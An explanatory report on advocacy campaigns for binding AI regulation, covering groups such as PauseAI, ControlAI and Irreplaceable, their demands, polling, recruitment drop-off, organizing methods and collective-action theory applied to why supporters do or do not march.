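# How public campaigns for binding AI oversight gain enough participation to succeed

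## What the campaigns demand and what counts as taking part

Since 2023, campaign groups in Europe and North America have asked governments to impose enforceable rules on the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some campaigners want development to stop, while others would let it continue under supervision. Both need governments to act, and to achieve that they need people who will do more than agree with them.

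Most of the groups want binding oversight, meaning rules on AI developers that a public authority can enforce by law. A voluntary commitment can contain similar or even stricter rules, but no regulator or court can hold a company to it. Anthropic promised to pause if its AI became too dangerous, then dropped the promise in February 2026, as campaigners complained in SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026). If a statute had required the pause, the company would have needed a legislature to remove the requirement. Six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is also voluntary, so a company can leave it without breaking the law.

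### The groups

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing advanced AI. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it (Kahn, 2023). No moratorium followed. PauseAI, which started the same year, demands more. Its *Theory of Change* asks for a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Most campaigners use "pause" to mean that training of more powerful systems stops until stated safety conditions are met.

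PauseAI does not expect any country to stop alone, because that country would lose its lead to rivals. It sees two alternatives. Governments could sign a treaty, as they did for blinding laser weapons and CFCs, with a few countries starting and others joining later. The halt could also come through the supply chain, because Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used in training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC relies on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three paused, the whole industry would have to. A chip company that paused by choice would be making another voluntary commitment, but a government could also order the pause. PauseAI's volunteers hold protests, write to and meet politicians, and run local groups.

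PauseAI US shares PauseAI's name and aim but is a separate legal entity, a distinction its founder, Holly Elmore, has had to explain to donors. The Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore* lists the group's methods as public education and grassroots lobbying for a treaty.

Other groups set the limit at superintelligence, an AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities. ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded in 2023, wants a law prohibiting its development. The group works mainly by briefing lawmakers one at a time, and has done so in the British Parliament since November 2024. But in its public *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems and does not call for a prohibition, so a politician who signs the statement has not endorsed a ban.

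The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was a research organisation for most of its history. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's campaign site, calls for an international treaty banning superintelligence, arguing that a ban in one country would only move the work elsewhere. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado* reports that MIRI published a draft agreement in May 2026, modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute has also moved towards seeking a prohibition, in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It lists faith leaders, national security staff and actors among the signatories, alongside AI researchers.

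Four newer groups center their work on crowds and volunteers. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, leads Stop the AI Race, which held its first march under that name in March 2026. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, Harry Atkinson, who had worked in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded the British group Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear evidence and deliberate, to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops.

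In the United States, Vael Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. It trains volunteers to lead teams, especially in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, so that candidates face questions about AI while they are still forming their positions. Irreplaceable launched in August 2026. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported that climate activists, civil-rights leaders and leaders of national unions founded it. Its first large action was a national walkout on October 20, and it sums up its aims as "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown".

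### How the demands differ

| Demand | What it would require | Who asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause treaty | States halt frontier training until it is safe | PauseAI, PauseAI US |
| Ban on superintelligence | A law or treaty forbids building it | ControlAI, MIRI, Future of Life Institute; Stop the AI Race by November 2026 |
| Conditional pause by companies | Each chief executive promises to stop if the others do | Stop the AI Race in March and July 2026 |
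| "Freeze" | New development stops until the public has a say, a share of the gains and better protection | Irreplaceable and partner groups |
| Citizens' assemblies | Panels of citizens take legally binding decisions | Pull the Plug |
| Liability | Companies and governments answer for harm | Humans in Control |
| Licensing and audits | Developers need a permit, or must admit outside inspectors | No group's headline demand |

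The campaigns do not march for licences or audits (last row), although governments ordinarily use both to regulate aircraft and medicines, and a treaty or a bill would probably need something like them. One marcher who spoke to Transformer did propose licences, but for uses of AI rather than for its developers. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, has given a tactical reason for the preference. He argues that a movement needs one simple demand to gather around, and that the result that matters most is a large body of people who understand the danger. He says those people will then also be there to support an international agency, verification or agreed red lines.

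Making a demand simple also makes it vague. In an exchange recorded by the AI Safety Newsletter, the policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the newly released Statement on Superintelligence gave no details of how a moratorium would work and did not address how hard one would be to carry out. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a consensus statement is a way to get people to work out the details. Both points seem right at different stages of a campaign, because a slogan can attract supporters but a legislature needs specific terms to vote on.

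"Freeze" is the loosest of the demands. Irreplaceable took the word from the early 1980s campaign to halt the nuclear arms race, which Lovely's *Freeze AI!* (2026) also examined for lessons. The national organisers set the three conditions in the table, while students at Florida A&M mostly talked about surveillance (WTXL, *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*). An organiser in Colorado wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres (Denver7, *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*).

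A pause and a ban are also more alike than their names suggest. Humans in Control's long-term goal is an international agreement under which nobody may develop superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. This is a ban that such evidence could lift. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, argues for stopping soon on the grounds that nobody knows where the line to superintelligence lies. Anyone who accepts this has to support stopping some way short of superintelligence, which is close to PauseAI's position.

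The campaigns differ more sharply over who has to act. In March 2026 Stop the AI Race demanded only that every AI lab's chief executive commit publicly to pausing if every other lab did the same. The commitment would be voluntary, and the campaign asked nothing of governments. By July, the wording quoted in Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) required the other labs to do so "credibly". SFist pointed out that Chinese companies would have to agree as well. PauseAI's British branch made a similar request of the companies at a joint march with Pull the Plug in February, but PauseAI (2026) presented it as a first step towards binding international regulation. By November Stop the AI Race was addressing governments too, and La Nación reported that its marchers wanted Presidents Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. The same month, protesters outside Anthropic's offices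 carried signs against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems upgrade their own intelligence without human intervention, and Africanews' *US* (2026) listed strict government regulation among their central demands.

### A safety law as a public good

Whatever its wording, a law of this kind is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped to obtain it. Suppose Congress barred companies from training a certain class of system without a licence, and the rule prevented a disaster. It would protect the people who had lobbied for it for two years, their neighbours who never wrote a letter, and the engineers whose employer had fought the bill. Nobody could withdraw the protection from people who had not taken part, and protecting one person would not leave less protection for anyone else.

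The term "public good" describes only the benefit, so a licence rule could still leave some people worse off on balance, such as investors who had counted on faster development. The campaigns' demands are also public goods to different degrees. Protection from a catastrophe is the purest example, whereas liability compensates the particular person a system has harmed, and limits on data centres matter most to the people who live beside them.

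The same problem arises between countries. If the danger is worldwide, as MIRI holds, a country that stays outside a treaty still gets whatever safety the signatories' restraint provides, while its own companies can keep developing AI. This is why the treaty proposals cover the whole world and why Humans in Control wants an agreement that the parties can verify.

### Stages of success

Campaigns can succeed in part, and their own accounts do not always distinguish the stages of success. Campaigners first gain access, when politicians or their staff agree to meet them. The issue then reaches the agenda, when somebody introduces a bill or an amendment or a candidate has to take a position. The later stages are a vote, a law, and enforcement by an authority with the staff and powers to act when a company disobeys.

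ControlAI's record in Britain shows how far apart the early stages can be. The group has had considerable access, briefing more than 150 parliamentarians. More than 100 lawmakers have gone further and support its campaign, but that support is not a vote. Its list of supporters includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. ControlAI also advised on a 2026 amendment, backed by more than ten MPs, which put one specific power on the agenda by proposing that ministers be able to order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

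Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets a timeline for winning binding rules. The group means to build a base in 2026 and a coalition in 2027, press every politician for a position in 2028, and push a new president and Congress to legislate in the first hundred days of 2029, with binding rules enacted by January 1, 2030. The plan ends there and sets no date for enforcement, although a rule that nobody enforces constrains companies about as much as a voluntary commitment does.

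In the near term, Humans in Control instead seeks executive action by whoever wins the 2028 election. A president can take such action without a vote in Congress, but a later president can often undo it just as easily. A treaty adds steps because governments must negotiate, sign and ratify it, then check that the others comply.

### The ladder of participation

Participation means any act that requires some effort or sacrifice from the supporter. Telling a pollster that AI needs stronger rules requires almost none, so it ranks lowest and hardly counts.

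The next form of participation is signing, which takes most people a minute and an email address, though the difficulty depends on who signs. In July 2026 staff of competing AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, which presumably made signing much easier for his employees than if he had opposed it.

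Emailing a representative takes slightly more effort, though ControlAI's online tool reduces it. Meeting one takes preparation, perhaps a day off work, and some nerve. PauseAI holds that any volunteer can become an amateur lobbyist. In April 2026, PauseAI US was preparing a peaceful demonstration on Capitol Hill together with meetings with members of Congress, Elmore told Fortune (2026). Marching takes a day and makes the supporter publicly visible. Supporters can also pledge to march in Washington through MIRI's campaign, and the pledges take effect only if enough other people make them.

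Regular volunteering takes less effort on any one day than a march in another city, but it goes on for months. Humans in Control asks volunteers for recurring time and responsibility for a team or project, and says it is too early to tell whether they will stay. Paid work does not belong on the ladder, because an organiser's paid hours are poor evidence of public commitment. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*, a hostile account, reported that Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week and had not disclosed its donors, and quoted a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing, a paid imitation of a grassroots movement. The students who walk out of class at an organiser's invitation are not paid, so their act still counts.

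The most demanding acts put a person's livelihood or health at risk. A walkout can carry far more risk for an employee whose contract forbids it than for a student. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* displays his accusation that the companies are gambling with people's lives. A year earlier, Guido Reichstadter, who had helped found a separate group called Stop AI, sat outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days taking only vitamins and electrolytes, while Trazzi began his own hunger strike at Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded, according to Morgan's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), but the strikes drew press coverage.

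Not every group wants its supporters to go this far. Morgan notes that PauseAI does not allow civil resistance or direct action. Pull the Plug encourages it. A press report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes a bartender who had never done anything like it filming two fellow members unfurling a banner at a technology industry dinner.

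## How supporters are recruited and where they drop out

About two in three American adults tell pollsters that the government has done too little to regulate AI, which comes to more than 150 million people. ControlAI's mailing list has a little over 200,000 names across the United States and Britain. PauseAI's British branch can count on about 100 people to turn up when asked. Supporters drop out at several points between holding this opinion and turning up, and for different reasons.

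### What people tell pollsters

The best measure of how many Americans want more AI regulation comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults between June 16 and July 19. The center uses a panel whose members are chosen by random sampling, so nobody can volunteer. Interviewers asked whether the government "has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount" to regulate AI. Sixty-eight percent answered too little, 22 percent about right and 8 percent too much. Four months earlier, 65 percent had said too little, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want regulation, but 58 percent of Republicans also said too little.

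This question is weak because "regulate" covers so many different policies. Somebody who wants rules on chatbots for teenagers gives the same answer as somebody who wants inspectors inside OpenAI. In the same survey, 69 percent expected AI to damage privacy and 61 percent expected it to make children less safe online.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers policies closer to those the campaigns want. The institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, asking them to choose between pairs of policies. For the most capable models, 65 percent chose required government review and 22 percent chose voluntary review. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The institute drew its sample from opt-in online panels, so its figures deserve less trust than Annenberg's. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), a telephone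 survey of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia in October, found similar support, with nearly seven in ten wanting the government to do more rather than leave companies to regulate themselves.

Support for a pause depends heavily on what alternative the pollster offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found just under two-thirds of adults in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. The AI Policy Institute tested a very similar policy, which it called a ban. Nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until research showed them to be safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. So perhaps one voter in five prefers the demand that PauseAI marches for, while most of the others who accept it would rather have standards. That is still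 tens of millions of people, but far fewer than the headline figures suggest.

International agreements divide people more than domestic rules do. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reported a May 2026 survey of 1,002 registered voters in which six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 55 percent supported coordinating with allies on standards, a far milder idea than a treaty with China.

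The polls also disagree about how young people view AI, which matters to campaigns that recruit on campuses. The AI Policy Institute found that only 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, against 73 percent of those 65 and over. Annenberg found nearly the reverse, with 47 percent of adults under 30 expecting AI's effect on the country to be negative, against 30 percent of the oldest group. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), also found more worry among people under 30 than among those over 60. The questions differed, but two of the three polls found more concern among the young, and one of those two has the better sample, so campuses are probably a reasonable place to look for recruits.

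None of these answers required respondents to weigh AI against other issues. In the Fox survey, 40 percent called it extremely urgent to address AI regulation and another 37 percent called it very urgent. But when Gallup asked voters what mattered most in the 2026 midterm elections, the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). A voter can sincerely want AI rules and still give her limited free time to another issue.

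### What a signature adds

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter collected more than 30,000 signatures, and its Statement on Superintelligence passed 100,000 within months. The institute counted these signatures itself, using online forms that anyone could fill in. The 2023 list at first included people who had never signed, among them Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

Greenpeace's Climate Vote project collected 223,737 pledges from British voters in about a year by knocking on 50,000 doors and training 2,500 volunteers. These figures come from a comparison of British campaigns by lgonza, a member of the volunteer group Torchbearer Community, and a co-author. Yet Greenpeace generated only 10,315 emails to parliamentary candidates, about one for every 22 pledges. Emailing a candidate takes a few minutes, so the drop suggests that most people who sign a pledge do nothing further.

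Shorter lists of professors or politicians help a campaign even though nobody expects the signatories to run a local group. Their names make the cause look respectable to undecided people and give journalists something to report. PauseAI's German branch got 152 professors to sign a call for red lines on AI, and its British branch got about 60 politicians to sign an open letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

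### Four steps to a peace march

The sociologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured where a movement loses people in *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987). In October 1983, about half a million people marched in The Hague against stationing American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and Oegema telephoned just over a hundred residents of a community south of Amsterdam before and after the march.

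They divided the process of joining the march into four steps. First, a person has to sympathize with the cause. Then a call to take part has to reach her, whether through friends, an organization she belongs to, the post or the news. Next, she has to want to go. Finally, she has to overcome any obstacles on the day, such as a shift at work or a sick child.

| Step completed | Share of all residents, approximately |
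|---|---|
| Sympathized with the movement | 75% |
| Had also heard a call to take part | just under 60% |
| Also intended to go | 10% |
| Went | 4% |

The sample is so small that the last row represents about five people. However, the national turnout supports that row's figure, since half a million marchers were a little under 4 percent of the Dutch population.

The movement lost fairly few people because they were unsympathetic or had not heard the call. The largest loss came between hearing the call and deciding to go, when about five in six people dropped out. More than half of those who decided to go then stayed at home. A movement that measured only its turnout would not know at which stage it had lost people, and might spend its money persuading people who already agreed.

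The peace movement was unusually well placed to reach people because Dutch churches had been organizing local groups against nuclear weapons since 1977, and unions and political parties had joined in. A sympathizer was quite likely to hear about the march from somebody she knew. The march also had a date and a specific decision to oppose. AI campaigns have had far less of this local organization, and they have less often had a set date or a specific decision to oppose.

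### Where the AI campaigns lose people

No one has followed a sample of the public through these four steps for an AI campaign. The nearest substitute is the campaigns' own numbers, which cover different countries and periods.

| What was counted | Number | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Names on ControlAI's mailing list, about a quarter of them British | 200,000+ | ControlAI, through lgonza |
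| People who wrote to a US or UK lawmaker with ControlAI's tools, December 2024 to January 2026 | 30,000+ | ControlAI |
| Messages those people sent | 160,000+ | ControlAI |
| Emails from ControlAI's British subscribers | 10,000+ | ControlAI, through lgonza |
| Parliamentary signatures credited to the British emails | 5 to 10 | An estimate in lgonza's post |
| Applications to volunteer with PauseAI, all countries | about 200 a month | PauseAI's leaders |
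| People who reliably join PauseAI UK's events or actions | about 100 | PauseAI UK |
| PauseAI UK volunteers who work behind the scenes more than three hours a month | about 20 | PauseAI UK |

Every figure is self-reported, and all the groups were raising money or arguing for more when they published their figures. Some of ControlAI's staff founded Torchbearer Community, and the two groups work together. lgonza's post declares the conflict of interest.

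The campaigns reach few people directly. ControlAI's British mailing list has about 50,000 names, roughly one adult in a thousand. News coverage and YouTube videos reach many more, but videos seldom include a call to attend a specific event. In the Dutch case, about four in five sympathizers had heard a call to take part. If the share for AI is anywhere near as low as the mailing list suggests, nobody has asked most sympathizers to act.

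A fairly large share of people already on the list go on to contact their lawmakers. ControlAI (2026) reports that over 30,000 people had done so, which would be about 15 percent of the list if all of them were on it. They sent about five messages each. Some of that may be persistence, but an American has two senators and a representative, and can easily write to all three in one sitting. The number of people is therefore a better measure of participation than the number of messages.

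The effect of the emails is harder to determine. If 10,000 British emails produced five to ten signatures, each signature took at least 1,000 emails. ControlAI's other signatures came mostly through its briefings. The estimate of five to ten excludes any politicians the emails made more willing to accept a briefing, and may include some who would have signed anyway.

PauseAI receives two hundred applications a month. If one applicant in ten became a regular volunteer, the movement would gain 240 volunteers a year, but PauseAI has not published the share who stay. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes acknowledge that the organization had no way to count participation until it adopted an emailing tool called Activoice in 2026. They wrote the post as an appeal for funds, and they say newcomers are arriving faster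 than the organization as a whole can take them in, though some national branches have room. They conclude that PauseAI's capacity to train people limits its growth more than a shortage of willing people does.

That is partly convincing, since somebody who fills in a volunteer form and hears nothing for a month will probably not fill in another. However, PauseAI UK's estimates suggest that willingness varies widely even among people who have been welcomed. For every volunteer who does regular work behind the scenes, about five will come to an event when asked. More staff could help some of those five do more, but others are presumably already doing as much as they want to.

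Barriers also stop people who have decided to act. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's post, a co-founder of PauseAI Australia recalled spending about six hours on a first email to a politician. It led to a meeting with a staff member, who said that AI was not the politician's department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The co-founder left confused and demoralized. The Australian group now shares sample emails and compares the replies, and an experienced member can attend a first meeting with a new volunteer. Letting volunteers divide the stages between them can also save a meeting that would otherwise be lost. One supporter in Tasmania wrote a single letter, was offered a meeting, and asked another member to attend in their place.

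Other people never see anything they could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was job losses, including his own, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." An invitation from another driver might change his mind about that, but another statistic about risk is unlikely to.

### Why friends matter more than conviction

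Research on other movements gives that guess some support. David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson (1980) found that most people who joined a range of religious and political groups had already known a member. About four in five recruits to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement in the United States, had. Hare Krishna was the notable exception. Its members lived apart from the rest of society and had few outside friends to invite, so they approached strangers in public places.

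Friends may tell people about a movement, and they may also affect whether people who have already heard and agreed take part. Doug McAdam's *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986) separated these two effects. In 1964 civil-rights groups invited students, most of them white and from the North, to spend the summer registering Black voters in Mississippi. Supporters of segregation murdered three campaigners in the first days. McAdam found the application forms of 959 accepted applicants, of whom 720 went and 239 withdrew.

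The students who went and those who withdrew had all volunteered for a dangerous project, and their forms showed no great difference in how strongly they believed in it. Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil-rights work before and, above all, had close friends who were also going. Acquaintances made much less difference. A student who thought about withdrawing would have had to explain it to a close friend who was still going.

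The study cannot prove that the friendships caused people to go, because friends tend to resemble each other in ways that application forms don't record. McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen (1993) also found later that ties can either encourage or discourage participation. In da Rui and Fournes's reading, the effect depends on the balance between people who make joining feel natural and people who make it embarrassing. For example, an engineer whose closest colleagues think AI risk is a joke has many ties, but most of them discourage her from joining.

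As the Hare Krishna case suggests, recruiting through friends only reaches people whom members already know. PauseAI's German branch looks for leaders of new local groups among its volunteers and in communities already devoted to AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. This is a sensible way to find committed people quickly, but their friends are likely to have similar jobs and degrees. Humans in Control is deliberately looking for students, parents, and people in small cities and rural areas instead. Finding these recruits will take longer, but each could bring in friends whom the existing campaigns do not reach.

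### Mobilizing and organizing

In *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han distinguished two ways a campaign can involve willing supporters, mobilizing and organizing. Mobilizing means getting as many people as possible to do one thing, such as send an email before a vote. The campaign designs the act, makes it easy, and asks everyone on its list. Organizing means teaching supporters to choose tactics, run meetings and recruit others themselves. It takes long conversations and a willingness to hand over jobs that a paid employee would do faster.

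Han compared more and less active local chapters of two national associations, one of doctors and one of environmentalists. The most active chapters tried to turn out large numbers of people and also used each action to find people who could take on more. Chapters that relied on a few experts working alone stayed small, however good their information was.

ControlAI's emailing tool is an almost pure example of mobilizing. Sending a message takes about a minute, and the tool can handle another 10,000 users at almost no extra cost. But supporters use it alone and don't meet anyone who might ask them to do something else.

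PauseAI wants its volunteers to train the next set of volunteers, an approach that da Rui and Fournes call recursive organizing. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a local leader plan the first event, then travels to the city to help hand out leaflets. The new group then joins a monthly call with the other groups and can use topics and activities that the national branch prepares. Some early groups ended when one or two people moved away or became busy, so the branch also tries to make sure that a group survives when its leader leaves.

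PauseAI also holds training conferences. About 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium and started a project for volunteer lawyers. PauseAI France is the best evidence so far that the method can produce new groups. It has more than 100 paying members, pays its own staff, and opened ten local groups in about six months. One successful branch does not show that the others will follow, and this one had a founder, Fournes, who worked on it full-time and unpaid for most of two years.

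The British branch finds that people sign up more readily for a talk or conference than for a protest, so it schedules these events close to protests and invites their audiences to join. Protest turnout has also risen and fallen with the hours organizers put into each protest, as one would expect if most people come because somebody asked them.

Humans in Control calls its organizing structure the snowflake model. Paid staff recruit and train volunteer leaders, and each leader recruits and runs a team, so every volunteer has a relationship with one particular person. Jon Warnow, who became executive director in August 2026, co-founded the climate group 350.org and helped organize the People's Climate March. Humans in Control planned presentations in towns across the country for November 14. Giving a presentation demands more than attending a rally because the volunteer has to explain AI risk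 to neighbors. The organization's leaders want to see whether volunteers stay and whether teams keep going without close direction from staff, which is the right test of this model.

### What the campaigns spend

Organizing takes staff time, and these organizations are small. PauseAI, a federation with groups in more than 15 countries, says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or about $200,000 a year. Its British branch costs about £100,000 a year. PauseAI US, a separate organization, had three employees in mid-2026. ControlAI had fewer than 15 people at the start of that year, about three of whom worked on the British Parliament.

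In mid-2026 PauseAI had only enough money to last until October. According to Da Rui and Fournes, $300,000 a year would let the group keep its executive team and hold two training conferences. About $1 million would add two regional organizers, a policy director and a fundraiser, and about $3.5 million would pay for five regional organizers and the first paid advertising. Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. He bases this on how much volunteers have done with very little. But to check his prediction, a donor would need to know how many applicants are still active after six months and what it costs to train an organizer, and PauseAI was only then setting up the database that could provide these figures.

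Humans in Control's public appeal does not include a budget. The group consists of two legal entities because American law prevents its charitable arm from paying for some of its work with candidates. It accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. This policy protects its independence but rules out donations from some of the richest people who say they are worried about AI.

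### Testing messages on what people do

Campaigns often choose their wording by asking which version people agree with. The AI Policy Institute described federal oversight in eight ways and found that support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Support varied partly because the policies differed, not just the wording. More importantly for recruitment, respondents only had to give an opinion, and the Dutch study found that most people who agreed with a march and had heard of it never intended to go.

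Han's *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016) reports experiments in which two civic associations, one focused on health and one on the environment, sent some supporters an ordinary request and others a request that tried to build a relationship with them. The second kind of request made people more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings. This is useful to AI campaigns because the experiments changed only the way of asking and kept the cause the same. However, the effect could be weaker for a group that people have only just discovered, because health and environmental groups have a longer history with their supporters.

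PauseAI now has the means to run a similar test. During its French campaign on jobs, supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers through Activoice. PauseAI did not report a comparison with an appeal about losing control of AI, so it is unclear which would have prompted more emails. To find out, it could divide its list at random, send each half a different appeal, and count the emails that follow. It would also help to count who is still volunteering six months later. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other harms from AI, so an appeal that doubled recruitment might also change what the members want to campaign for.

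## Why people who agree leave the work to others

Most of the Dutch peace movement's sympathizers heard the call to march but never decided to go. Some may not have cared much, but the economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that even people who badly want a result and think clearly about how to get it may stay at home.

### Olson's argument

Many political scientists before Olson assumed that people with a shared interest would organize to pursue it. Olson thought this was wrong for large groups. Suppose a million people want a safety law. The law is a public good, so they would all benefit from it whether or not they helped to pass it. Helping takes time or money, and in a group that size one person's help makes no noticeable difference to whether the law passes. Each person therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. If they all reason this way,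 the law fails, even if every one of them would have given up a Saturday to get it.

Olson allowed for two exceptions. In a small group, one member may gain enough to pay for the whole effort herself, and members notice when somebody shirks. A handful of AI companies opposing a bill are in roughly this position. A large group needs either coercion or what Olson called selective incentives, private rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. Some American unions won contracts that made membership a condition of the job, and farm organizations offered their members insurance. Olson concluded that much lobbying was a by-product of organizations that people had joined for other reasons.

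Taken literally, the theory predicts that almost nobody votes in a national election, yet millions do. In 1968 the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook dealt with this by adding a term for the satisfaction a voter gets from the act itself. The same condition works for a march. A person takes part if

*pB + D > C*

Here *p* is the chance that her act decides the outcome, *B* is how much she values the outcome, *D* is the satisfaction of taking part, and *C* is what she gives up to do so.

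### One person and one march

A nurse in Baltimore who wants binding oversight of AI might hear about a march in Washington that would cost her $150 for the train, food and a day off. If the law would reduce her own risk of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point, *B* is about $100,000, because American regulators value preventing one death at $10 million or more. If *p* is one in 10 million, roughly the chance that Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin gave one voter in the closest states of deciding the 2008 presidential election, then *pB* is one cent. If enjoying the day and feeling better for having gone are worth another $100 to her, the left side comes to $100.01, which is less than the $150 cost, so she stays at home.

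A frightening documentary that made the law seem ten times as valuable to her would add nine cents to her expected benefit from going. But if a friend's offer of a lift reduced the cost to $90, she would go. If somebody counts only her own benefit, her decision depends almost entirely on *D* and *C*. This fits McAdam's finding that close friends mattered more than conviction among the Mississippi volunteers.

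The formula's weakness is that *D* can explain either choice. If she marches, her satisfaction must have been high enough, and if she doesn't, it must have been too low. A researcher can test the condition only by changing one of the terms and watching what people do.

### Counting the benefit to everyone

Olson claimed that even an unselfish member of a large group would have no reason to contribute, because her contribution would be too small to notice. Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan reached a different conclusion about elections in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007). They pointed out that a voter may care about how the result affects other people, and a tiny chance of helping hundreds of millions of people can be worth a lot.

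To rework the example, let *N* be the number of other people who benefit, *b* the benefit to each of them, and *a* the weight the nurse gives to a stranger's benefit compared with her own. The condition becomes

*p(B + aNb) + D > C*

Suppose the law is worth $100,000 to each of the about 340 million other Americans, and she gives a stranger one-hundredth of the weight she gives herself. Then *aNb* is $340 billion, and even a one in 10 million chance of securing the law is worth $34,000 to her.

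| Chance that she decides the outcome | Value if she counts only herself | Value if she counts everyone | Does she march, with *D* = $100 and *C* = $150? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 cent | $34,000 | Only if she counts everyone |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 cents | $340 | Only if she counts everyone |
| 1 in 100 billion | almost nothing | $3.40 | No |

So the result reverses, but only if *p* is not too small. In an election, there is reason to expect it won't be. The chance that one vote decides a reasonably close race falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, while the number of people who benefit grows, so the two changes roughly cancel. No similar rule applies to a march, since no senator's vote depends on whether 10,000 or 10,001 people came.

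That alone does not make *p* zero. If 10,000 extra marchers would raise the chance of a law by one percentage point, each of them raises it by one in a million on average, although nobody could tell which one mattered. This is a good reply to Olson's point about contributions too small to notice. But nobody knows whether 10,000 extra marchers would add one percentage point, a thousandth of a point or nothing. They could even do harm: Da Rui and Fournes list an association with violence among the ways their movement could fail, and a person who expected a march to turn violent would have an unselfish reason to stay away.

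The formula also compares marching only with doing nothing. A nurse who gives strangers that much weight should ask whether spending the day phoning her senators' offices would help them more.

The value of *p* also depends on other people. If the nurse thinks the law will pass without her, or will fail whatever she does, her chance of deciding the outcome is close to zero, and caring about everyone gives her little reason to go. The Minnesota truck driver who said there was nothing he could do to control AI was in effect setting *p* at zero. Da Rui and Fournes think this fatalism is self-fulfilling, because nobody opposes a race that everyone believes is unstoppable. They have a point, but telling people that the movement is growing could either give them hope or persuade them that it doesn't need their help.

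### Why a large group need not fail

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell questioned Olson's claim about size in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They argued that the cost of a public good doesn't always rise with the number of people who share it. A town that doubles in size may need twice as many parks, but a law costs about the same to obtain whether it protects three million people or 300 million. A larger group also has more money and is more likely to include a few unusually committed people.

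A campaign that needs 1,000 people to work for it every week would have to recruit one in ten adults in a town of 10,000 adults, but only one in 260,000 among the 260 million adults in the United States. The national campaign could therefore have all the workers it needs even if nearly everyone left the work to others.

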